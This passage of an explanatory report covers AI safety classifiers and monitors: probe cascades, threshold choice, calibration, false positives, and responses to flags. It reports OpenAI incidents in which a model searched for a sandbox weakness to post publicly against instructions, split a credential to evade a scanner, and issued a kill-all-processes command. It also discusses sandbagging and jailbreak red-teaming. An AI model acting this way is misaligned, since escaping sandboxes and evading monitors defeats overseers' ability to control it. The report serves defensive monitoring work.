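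Both changes helped when Anthropic tried them separately, and together they gave the lowest rate of successful attacks. Another loss, which used only the highest score so far, did worse, probably because the classifier then learns from just one token at a time.

The weighting also affects what a score means. Even if half of all exchanges that begin with the safety paragraph end in weapons instructions, the probe should give the paragraph a low score. A probe score of 0.2 therefore does not mean that one in five exchanges with that score is harmful. A provider that needs calibrated scores, which can be read as probabilities, has to check the probe's scores against known outcomes and adjust them.

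### Combining the two scores

In the final system the probe reads every exchange. When its score passes the first threshold, an exchange classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × external classifier's logit

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2 (a score of 0.88) and the external classifier gives −6 (0.002). With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the final logit is 1.1 − 2.7 = −1.6, and the final score is 0.17. Averaging the two scores with the same weights would have given 0.49. Combining logits lets a very confident classifier outweigh a moderately confident one, whereas in an average of scores, 0.02 and 0.002 have nearly the same effect even though 0.002 indicates much more confidence.

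Keeping the probe's logit at the second stage is worthwhile because the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, they agreed less about which were most suspicious than the two external classifiers did with each other. The external classifiers are language models that read text, so they make similar mistakes. Combining the probe with the classifier built on Haiku 4.5 worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers. The exact weights hardly matter, since weighting them equally was close to the best option.

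### What the finished system achieved

Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a classifier scores real traffic without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged.

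Anthropic also had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, over about 198,000 attempts. The attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The table compares the system with the three earlier ones, using results from Cunningham and colleagues. Compute is shown relative to the first generation.

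| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation (separate prompt and response classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

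The final system needs about an eighth of the computing used by the cascade without a probe, and about a fortieth of that used by the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, whereas the original classifiers added 23.7%. With so small an increase, a provider has little financial reason to leave any traffic unchecked.

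The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The last system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one discovery is too few to rank it above the two before it. Pooling the three newer systems, which all score the response together with its prompt, gives a more convincing comparison with the first generation. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against these three, and a difference that large from the first generation would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. There is therefore better evidence that scoring the whole exchange helps than that any later refinement does.

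For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the contest's eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective. If so, the table understates how robust the newer systems are.

According to a footnote, experts working outside the reward programme found universal methods against the two-stage cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The failure to find a universal method against the final system after 1,736 hours therefore doesn't prove that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, however good the classifier was.

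Most of the drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% with the original classifiers to 0.05%, did not come from the new architecture. The first-generation design refused only 0.073% when Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison. The final system refuses more than the two before it, and about 40% more than the plain cascade. This may be partly because the probe tends to flag harmless science, though the figures come from different periods and partly from different models.

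Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged. That share includes any correct flags, so the false positive rate is unlikely to be higher than 0.05%. The number of people affected depends on the volume of traffic. Recall can't be estimated from the shadow deployment, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges passed without a flag.

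Cunningham and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a leading peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but the measurements are a company's tests of its own product. They cover only weapons content, where a response is harmful because of what it contains. Whether an agent is exceeding its authority, by contrast, is often unclear from the words of a single exchange.

### Reading the agent's reasoning and actions

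OpenAI has built a cascade for this second kind of question. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared in August, after some of the company's models broke into Hugging Face. It describes a monitor whose first stage, like Anthropic's, reads activations at every token the model produces. OpenAI had already added classifiers of this type to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse by users.

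OpenAI's later stages are quite different from Anthropic's. When the first stage finds something suspicious, it passes the case to a series of automated investigators, each more capable and more expensive to run than the last. They check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. This takes longer than scoring a few tokens, and OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem.

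OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to get output from it. The figure varies a good deal between kinds of training and evaluation. If OpenAI's activation classifiers use as little compute as Anthropic's probe, nearly all of the monitoring compute goes to the investigators.

When OpenAI published the 20% figure, the monitor covered only training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools, so monitoring does not take 20% of OpenAI's total computing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing the monitored work made up. A spokesperson said that the cost was for internal research and that customers would not pay it.

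When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended a similar monitor to all outside use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no percentage. The 20% figure is therefore the best available guide to how much compute such monitoring takes, but it comes from internal work, where sessions may be very unlike an ordinary customer's.

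OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. In the tests, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers vary whether the monitor can read only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything together.

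Some of the tests plant a hint in the task and check whether it influenced the answer. Others check which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test material in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other developers can repeat these measurements on their own models.

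Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor more with some kinds of misbehaviour than others. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions usually gave a monitor enough evidence without the reasoning. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect from actions alone. If a model does poor work on a safety research task, its actions may look the same whether it failed on purpose or lacked the ability, but its reasoning may show which. Monitors also did better when the model had written more reasoning.

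Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, by contrast, improved when it did not read the agent's messages. It only has to decide whether the user authorised a particular command, and the agent's account of itself is mostly a distraction from that. OpenAI's monitor also has to work out what the agent was trying to do. A provider could reasonably leave out the agent's messages for the first job and include its reasoning for the second.

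The second job depends on models still writing down reasoning that a monitor can use, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and the monitor as an additional layer. It is also looking into methods that rely more on activations, because these methods do not depend on what the model writes down.

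## Choosing the threshold

The provider has to decide how high an exchange's score must be before the provider acts on it. That decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how rare the harm is.

### The cost rule

Suppose the score is calibrated, so that p is the probability that an exchange is harmful. Acting on a harmless exchange is a false alarm and causes a loss of C_false, while leaving a harmful one alone causes a loss of C_miss, the harm that acting would have prevented. Correct decisions add no loss.

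expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of not acting = p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss. Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), so the provider should act when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.01.

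C_miss is much smaller than the cost of a catastrophe, because most people who get forbidden help will never carry out an attack. If one in every 100,000 exchanges in the catastrophic category led to $1 billion of damage, C_miss would be $10,000. The table uses $10,000 for catastrophic harm and $10 for moderate harm. All the amounts are invented, and the thresholds are rounded.

| Response | Cost if the exchange is harmless | Threshold, catastrophic harm | Threshold, moderate harm |
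|---|---|---|---|
| Run a second classifier | $0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Withhold one answer | $0.10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| End the session | $1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Suspend the account | $100 | 1 in 100 | 10 in 11 |

The thresholds in each column differ by a factor of several hundred or more, although the harm is the same. A provider therefore needs a separate threshold for each response to each harm. The table assumes that every response would prevent all of the harm, which overstates the benefit of the milder ones. A second check costs the same whatever its result, so its exact threshold is its cost divided by C_miss, but at these sizes the difference from the threshold in the table is negligible.

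### When a second check pays for itself

A second check is useful only if its result could change what the provider does. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *From Detection to Decision* for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They set illustrative penalties of 1 for blocking a harmless input, 100 for letting an attack through and 0.5 for a review.

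Under the cost rule, a provider without a reviewer should block any input whose probability p of being harmful is above 1/101, or about 0.01. If the provider has a reviewer who is never wrong, review has a lower expected loss than allowing the input when 100p > 0.5, which means p > 0.005, and a lower expected loss than blocking it when 1 − p > 0.5, which means p < 0.5. The provider should therefore allow inputs below 0.005, review those between 0.005 and 0.5, and block the rest, so it blocks far fewer inputs outright than it would without a reviewer.

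This depends on the reviewer being accurate. Lan and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, with a threshold that missed no attacks in their calibration sample but rejected 98.6% of harmless inputs. A review then costs 0.5 + 0.986 × (1 − p), which is more than the 1 − p that blocking costs, for any p. The provider would save money by skipping review and blocking everything above 0.01.

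Google DeepMind has built a cascade with such a middle band. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that screens prompts for offensive hacking. Prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, those above an upper threshold count as attacks, and those in between go to a larger language model. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to the larger model and had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

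Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, runs a second check even on the exchanges that the probe scores highest. This seems safer when the probe is prone to giving harmless science very high scores, and it adds little computation because few exchanges score that high.

### Ten catastrophic exchanges in ten million

How many flags are correct depends on the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. Suppose a hypothetical provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are catastrophic. Its classifier has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, about the rate at which Anthropic's latest system flags traffic.

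- The classifier catches 9 of the 10 catastrophic exchanges.
- It also flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,990, which is about 5,000.
- Precision is 9 / 5,009, or about 0.18%.
- At five minutes a flag, human review takes about 417 hours a day, which is full-time work for 52 people.

With b for the base rate, the general formula is

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

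Better recall would hardly improve precision. A classifier that caught all 10 would have a precision of 0.20%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could raise only 9 false flags a day, a false positive rate of about 9 in 10 million, which is about 550 times lower than 0.05%. Reviewing the flags would then take an hour and a half.

At a precision of 0.18%, one flagged exchange in 557 is catastrophic. That rate is well above the cost table's threshold for ending a session (1 in 10,000) and well below its threshold for suspending an account (1 in 100). By these thresholds, the provider should end all 5,009 flagged sessions but not suspend any accounts without further evidence.

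### What one more catch costs

Precision is an average over all flags, so it can't show whether the threshold should move. To decide that, the provider has to look at the exchanges that a lower threshold would newly flag. Suppose the same provider can choose between three settings.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Extra false flags per extra catch |
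|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.005% | 7 | 500 | 71 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.05% | 9 | 5,000 | 2,250 |
| Low | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 5,000 false flags a day and catches one more catastrophic exchange every two days. About one in 10,000 of the added flags is therefore correct, which is the minimum needed to justify ending a session, so the change only breaks even. Across all flags at the low threshold, about one in 1,050 is still correct. A provider that judged by this average would keep lowering the threshold long after the extra flags had stopped being worthwhile.

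Google DeepMind's way of setting thresholds looks surprising at first. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate, and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. For hacking, one might expect misses to count for more. But the cost per exchange is

(1 − b) × C_false × false positive rate + b × C_miss × miss rate

If one exchange in a million is harmful, a false positive costs $1 and a miss costs $10,000, then the expected cost per exchange weights the false positive rate by about 1 and the miss rate by 0.01. The false positive rate gets more weight because harmless exchanges are a million times as common as harmful ones, while a miss costs only 10,000 times as much as a false positive. Weighting false positives heavily is therefore compatible with taking the harm seriously.

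### Why a score of 0.99 can mean one in ten thousand

The cost rule needs a probability, and a raw score usually isn't one. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because it would learn little from data in which one example in a million was harmful. Its scores then describe a world where half of all exchanges are harmful. To correct them, the provider multiplies the odds:

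true odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in training)

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1, and the odds in traffic are 1 to 999,999. The true odds are therefore 99 to 999,999, or roughly one in 10,000. The correction is equivalent to subtracting 13.8 from the logit of every score.

Run backwards, the same correction gives the raw score at which each response to catastrophic harm becomes worthwhile.

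| Response | Probability needed | Raw score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run a second classifier | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| Withhold one answer | 1 in 100,000 | 0.91 |
| End the session | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
| Suspend the account | 1 in 100 | 0.9999 |

A raw score of 0.5, the usual default threshold, means only that the exchange is as likely to be harmful as the average exchange. The scores needed for severe responses are very close together, just below 1, so a provider should store and compare logits rather than scores rounded to two decimals.

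The provider also has to estimate the base rate, which it can't observe directly because nobody counts the harmful exchanges the classifier misses. If the true rate were one in 100,000, an exchange scoring 0.99 would have about a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

The correction works only if harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same in traffic as they did in training, and the classifier was calibrated on its training data. Developers sometimes break the second condition deliberately. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers in which examples of a harm counted up to 12 times as much as examples without it. This weighting keeps the classifier from ignoring rare harms, but it also raises the scores. When they removed it from one classifier, the same threshold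 of 0.5 became stricter, and the false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0% and recall from 48.7% to 26.0%.

Temperature scaling, a common way of adjusting scores to known outcomes, divides every logit by the same positive number. Lan and colleagues tried it on Prompt Guard 2, a small detector for prompt injection. For the attacks that the larger version missed, it raised the average probability from 1.1% to 29%. That is less wrong, but the detector still missed them all at a threshold of 0.5, because the division can't change a logit's sign. It also can't change the order in which the classifier ranks inputs.

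They also tested Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to return calibrated probabilities. On 47,611 test inputs, its probabilities differed from the observed share of attacks by 54 percentage points on average, and it missed 65% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5. The scores were too low because 88% of the test inputs were attacks, but a provider would expect them to be too high on ordinary traffic. Providers therefore have to check calibration on their own traffic, even if the developer says the model is calibrated.

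### How errors and evidence add up over a session

A false positive rate of 0.05% applies to one exchange. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless session of n exchanges is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^n

For 200 exchanges this comes to about 9.5%, and for 1,000 it is 39%. At the 0.4% per-action rate of Claude Code's classifier, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic acknowledges that ending the session each time would be a serious problem for long tasks. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach, so a wrong block usually leads to one retry. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses this mode, contain a block, though some of those blocks will have been correct.

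Real errors are not independent. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that one detector, HERALD, wrongly flagged between 3% and 6% of prompts from a set of general instructions, depending on the model it was applied to, but none from two sets of coding and mathematics problems. When errors cluster like this, fewer sessions contain a false flag, but some users get several. The 9.5% is therefore close to the worst case for the share of sessions with a false flag, and it doesn't show how unevenly those flags are spread across users.

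Evidence against a user who is trying to cause harm adds up in the same way. If the classifier flags half of that user's attempts, the chance of at least one flag in five attempts is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. This is a reason to tolerate modest recall on single exchanges, unless the first success gives the user everything they need.

The provider can also wait for a second flag before it takes a severe step.

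| Rule | Harmless session of 200 exchanges | Harmful user, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one flag | 9.5% | 97% |
| Act on two flags | 0.5% | 81% |

Waiting for a second flag cuts false actions by a factor of about 20 but loses a sixth of the real cases. In the ten-million example, each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9 / 0.0005 = 1,800. One flag raises the probability of harm from one in a million to about one in 557. If a second exchange would be harmful only if the first was, an independent flag on it raises the probability to 76%.

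However, repeated flags are probably not independent, for either legitimate users or attackers. A virologist whose first question triggers a flag will probably trigger another with the next question, for the same reason. An attacker who has found a way past the classifier can use it five times in a row, so five attempts don't give the provider five independent chances to detect the attack. A second flag is much stronger evidence when it comes from a classifier that makes different mistakes.

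### What recent tests measured

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared a single threshold with a tiered gate. The test used 720 harmful prompts, 250 harmless prompts chosen because they resemble dangerous requests, and a small language model that answered most of the harmful prompts when it had no gate. The single gate blocked every prompt that Jev scored at 0.5 or more. The tiered gate blocked prompts scoring at least 0.9 and passed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, it let the model answer and then had Jev check the answer.

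| Policy | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Prompts in the review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 73.2% | 1.2% | None |
| Single gate at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | None |
| Tiered gate, 0.3 and 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Single gate, retuned to 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | None |
| Tiered gate, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The original tiered gate refused far fewer harmless prompts than the single gate. But a single gate with a better threshold also refused far fewer, and it let fewer harmful prompts through than the tiered gate did. Retuning the tiered gate put it slightly ahead again, but this was measured on the same prompts used to tune it. Much of the second check's apparent benefit therefore came from moving the threshold.

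The second check examined only the answer. It allowed "What is suicide?", which the single gate had blocked, but still blocked a question about choking an opponent in judo. It rejected 13 answers, 6 of which a manual review found to be safe. Anthropic's experience with exchange classifiers suggests that giving Jev the question as well might have helped.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, limiting refusals of harmless prompts to 10%. When they applied these thresholds to the remaining prompts, the refusal rate for harmless ones was 14%. This second group had only about 100 harmless prompts, so chance could easily explain the difference. That is a good reason to use many more harmless examples.

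A prompt also counts as "answered" whenever the model didn't refuse it. In a random sample of 40 answers to harmful prompts, 34 were harmful. Some harmful prompts were much harder to catch than others. At a threshold of 0.5, the single gate let through 0.4% of the harmful prompts from a standard set of blunt requests, but 7.5% of those written as close counterparts to the harmless prompts. A provider that tested only on the blunt set would think its choice of threshold hardly mattered.

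Da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured the block-or-pass decision on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapted | 70.8% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.6% | 4.8% | 99.3% |
| DistilBERT, adapted | 77.1% | 10.3% | 98.6% |

The precision is high because about 91% of the prompts were harmful. At the hypothetical provider's base rate of one in a million, only about one in 54,000 flags from the classifier with 99.4% precision would be correct. Ordinary traffic would cause fewer false alarms, since many of the harmless prompts were chosen to look harmful. But even if the false positive rate were a hundred times lower, only about one flag in 540 would be correct.

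The researchers chose not to tune the thresholds on their development data because those data contained no harmless prompts. Tuning on harmful examples alone pushes the threshold down, since there are no harmless prompts to trigger false alarms.

The best threshold also depends on the measure, so a published one can't simply be copied into another system. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's data, the threshold was 0.60 for the best F1 score on harmful prompts, 0.74 for the best average over both classes, and 0.765 for a 4% refusal limit. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that F1 for two common safety classifiers peaked at a threshold of about 0.1. F1 changes with the share of harmful examples and doesn't reflect how serious a miss is.

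### False positives on agent actions

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, the classifier's fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After a slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

The second stage lowered the false positive rate by 8.1 percentage points but raised the miss rate by 10.4 points. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), this would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. That is surely true for an overwritten scratch file but probably not for a deleted production database, particularly when a false block means just one retry. The miss rates are rough, but this estimate suggests that a provider should set a lower threshold for irreversible actions than for the rest.

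Other systems have shown much higher false positive rates. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tested a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. By default it blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, but with its classifier switched on for all types of action it blocked 18. It blocked 14 of those at a confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold would not have prevented them. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that read whole recorded runs, catch most attacks and raise an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. That rate is per run, so it isn't comparable with a rate per action.

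*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, gives a much less favourable account of Claude Code's classifier, reporting that an outside test of 253 actions found a false positive rate of 19.8% and a miss rate of 81%. The article is a secondhand summary on an obscure site, and another Claude model supplied most of the test's labels. The test also varied how vague the instructions were and how much damage an action could do, so its actions were unlike ordinary traffic. Only 160 of the actions reached the classifier, and changing the threshold could not have caught any dangerous action among the other 93.

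### Capping the refusal rate

Nobody knows C_miss or the base rate accurately, so providers tend to start from the refusal rate, which they can measure. Cunningham and colleagues set most of Anthropic's thresholds to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. To do this, a provider scores the conversations, sorts them by score, and puts the threshold where one in a thousand scores higher.

A provider can set a refusal-rate cap like this without examples of catastrophic harm, and can use it to estimate roughly how many customers it will annoy. The cap also allows fair comparisons, because two classifiers with the same refusal rate differ only in what they catch. It is only approximate, though, because customers' requests differ from those in WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, all the systems refused less than 0.1% of requests.

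*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a formal guarantee for this procedure. If a provider sets the threshold so that a share q of m harmless examples score above it, then with probability 1 − δ the true false positive rate is at most

q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

With a million examples, a q of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.24%. This bound is cautious, since the usual sampling error would be only about 0.003 percentage points. However, both calculations assume that future harmless traffic resembles the sample, and Anthropic's figures for the two differed.

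The same paper notes that the guarantee limits false positives but not misses. A classifier that flagged one exchange in a thousand at random would satisfy a 0.1% cap and catch only 0.1% of attacks. A threshold based on harmless traffic also doesn't change when harmful requests become more common, whereas in the cost example a tenfold increase would lower the raw score needed to end a session from 0.99 to 0.91. An average false positive rate of 0.1% can also hide a much higher rate among biologists. A provider can at least measure the rate separately for the groups it expects to affect most.

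The opposite method fixes the miss rate and lets the refusal rate vary. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats missed attacks as the risk and the share of harmless inputs that pass as the benefit. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for models that handle images as well as text, tried a conformal threshold, which uses labelled examples to keep the miss rate near a chosen level. The miss rate stayed between 8.4% and 11.5% in every variant. The audit also tried setting the threshold at each batch's average score, which flagged about half of any batch regardless of how much was unsafe. That would produce five million flags a day at the invented provider.

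When the classifier is weak, fixing the miss rate can require an impractical amount of review and block many harmless inputs. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the systems that Lan and colleagues tested had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, and they still blocked over 40% of harmless ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, the same detectors, and GPT-5.5 judging by itself, caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. Setting a miss rate also requires harmful examples that resemble future attacks, which are hardest to get for catastrophic harm.

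Anthropic's two-stage cascade uses both methods, setting the first threshold by misses and the second by refusals. This fits the cost rule well, although it uses no explicit costs.

### Low or high

The argument for a low threshold is that a missed attack could do far more harm than an interrupted session. If it does 10,000 times as much harm, a provider can justify thousands of interruptions to prevent one attack. Attackers also adapt, so recall is likely to be lower in deployment than in tests, and a low threshold leaves some margin for that.

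That margin is smaller than it seems, because an attack that the classifier scores like ordinary conversation will get past any threshold a provider could tolerate. The attacks that Prompt Guard missed had scores close to zero. Lowering the threshold helps catch borderline cases, but catching these attacks requires a better classifier.

False alarms also do harm that a fixed penalty per interruption doesn't capture. People avoid protections that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. People also become less attentive as they judge more alarms. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They were approving commands while coding, and trained reviewers would presumably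 do better, but anyone would find it hard to stay attentive through 5,000 flags with only nine real cases among them.

For catastrophic harm, the stronger argument is for a low threshold where the response is automatic and has little downside, and a much higher one where a person has to read the log or a user loses an account. A provider can then base the threshold for human review on the size of its review team. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day at five minutes a flag can read 960 flags a day, so the hypothetical provider would give them the 960 highest-scoring of its 5,009 flags and leave the rest to automatic responses.

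## What happens when a score crosses the threshold

A flag has an effect only if the provider attaches a response to it. The table lists seven responses, ordered by how much they burden a user who has done nothing wrong.

| Response | What it prevents | Cost to an innocent user | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a better classifier | Nothing by itself | A short delay at most | There is nothing to undo |
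| Warn the user | Accidents, and actions by the model that the user never wanted | A few seconds of attention | Yes |
| Withhold the response | This answer reaching the user | One lost answer | Yes, by answering after all |
| Hand over to a weaker model | Help that only the stronger model could give | A worse answer | Yes, by switching back |
| End the session | Later steps of the same plan or task | Lost context and unfinished work | Partly, since an agent's past actions remain |
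| Suspend the account | Further attempts from this account | All work with this provider until it restores access | Access yes, lost time no |
| Withdraw the model | All further use, by anyone | The same loss, for every customer at once | Yes, but customers may have rebuilt their work around another model |

A more severe response does not always prevent more harm. Withholding an answer keeps the user from getting it, while suspending the account an hour later only limits what the user does next. A determined attacker may also have a second account.

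There are also intermediate steps. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests and gives its monitoring more context about those accounts. An honest security tester in this group keeps her account but will get more refusals in every session.

### Stopping a response halfway

The safest approach is to let the model finish and classify the whole response before showing any of it. Users dislike waiting, so chat products usually display the text as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues designed the output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* to work this way. The system stops the response at the first token whose score passes the threshold, and the user keeps whatever appeared before that point.

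An appendix to the paper reports how often a response is already harmful by the time the output classifier stops it. The researchers took 10,000 complete responses that a model had produced under attack, and their system blocked 96.7% of these attempts. When the output classifier had blocked the attempt, they cut the response at the token where the score first passed the threshold. A language model then compared each fragment with the answer of a model that had no safety training, and judged 117 fragments harmful.

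Sharma and colleagues report this as 1.17% of jailbreaking attempts, so the denominator is all 10,000 attempts. That is a fair measure of how often an attacker gains something from a late stop, but not of how often the output classifier stops too late, because the input classifier had blocked some attempts before the model wrote anything. The researchers do not state how many responses the output classifier cut off. That number is at most 9,670, so at least 1.2% of the cut responses had already leaked harmful content. If the input classifier had blocked 9,000 attempts, only 670 cut responses would remain and the share would be 17%.

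The 96.7% block rate also includes the 117. Adding them to the roughly 330 attempts that the system did not block gives up to 447 attempts, or 4.5%, in which an attacker may have received something harmful. The attacks were also fixed, whereas someone who knew about the delay could ask the model to put the most important details first.

Software errors can make the leak worse. During human red-teaming of an earlier prototype, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. That is roughly a hundred words, enough for a list of quantities. Because of the bug, one report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject.

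A provider can reduce the amount of harmful text that reaches the user before the output stops by holding back the latest few dozen tokens, though this slightly delays the output. This would be particularly useful for a classifier that averages its scores over 16 tokens, like Anthropic's probe, because its score rises a little after the harmful text begins.

### Stopping an agent in mid-task

When a provider stops a chat, the worst remaining problem is the text already on the user's screen. Stopping an agent's session doesn't undo the actions it has already taken, which may include sending messages, changing files or publishing something.

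OpenAI describes an internal test in which a model built to work for long periods competed in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request, a public proposal to change shared code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and then opened the pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The method was a harmless training trick, but a password leaked the same way would have been just as hard to contain.

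Stopping an agent can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It copies the records, points the shop's website at the new database and deletes the old one. If the provider stops the agent after the website has switched but before the last records have arrived, some customers can't log in, even though the agent's plan was harmless. A provider should therefore pause an agent before ending the session, because a pause keeps the agent's working state and lets a person decide whether to finish the job or reverse it. The best time to pause is just before an irreversible step.

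Blocking only the suspicious step can leave the model free to find a way around the block. The same OpenAI model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from a test's servers, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and joined them when its program ran, so the scanner never received it whole. The model wrote in its own comments that it was getting around the scanner.

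This was one of the incidents that led OpenAI to monitor the whole sequence of actions. To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine. OpenAI may have rated this case low partly because the command timed out before it ran, but a monitor should not depend on such luck. The replays are only a rough test because they did not always reproduce the original behaviour.

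Whether blocking an action is enough depends on what the agent does next. OpenAI tested this for Astra with tasks that begin just after an automatic reviewer has refused an action. The model could give up, look for a safer method, retry a similar command or exploit a weak setting to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer. If that holds outside the test, a provider can more often block one step and let the agent continue.

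### Who decides, and how fast

Astra's misalignment monitor automatically stops potentially unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may then be asked to review the action before the task continues. On the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, the task stops. That makes sense because often no one is watching, but it means API customers are the most likely to be left with half-finished work. They would benefit from building tasks that can restart from any step. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks that seem unrelated to security.

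A misuse flag needs a different route, because asking the user would then mean asking the suspect for permission.

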